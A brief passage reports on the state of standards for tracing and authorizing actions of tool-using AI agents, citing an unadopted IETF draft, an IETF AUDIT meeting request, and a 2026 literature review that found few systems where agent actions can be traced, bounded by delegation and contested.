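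The auditing architecture is still an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted, and its current version expires in March 2027. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* is a request for a meeting to discuss forming a working group. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources up to mid-2026 in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found few documented systems in which people can reliably trace an agent's action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated and contest it afterwards.
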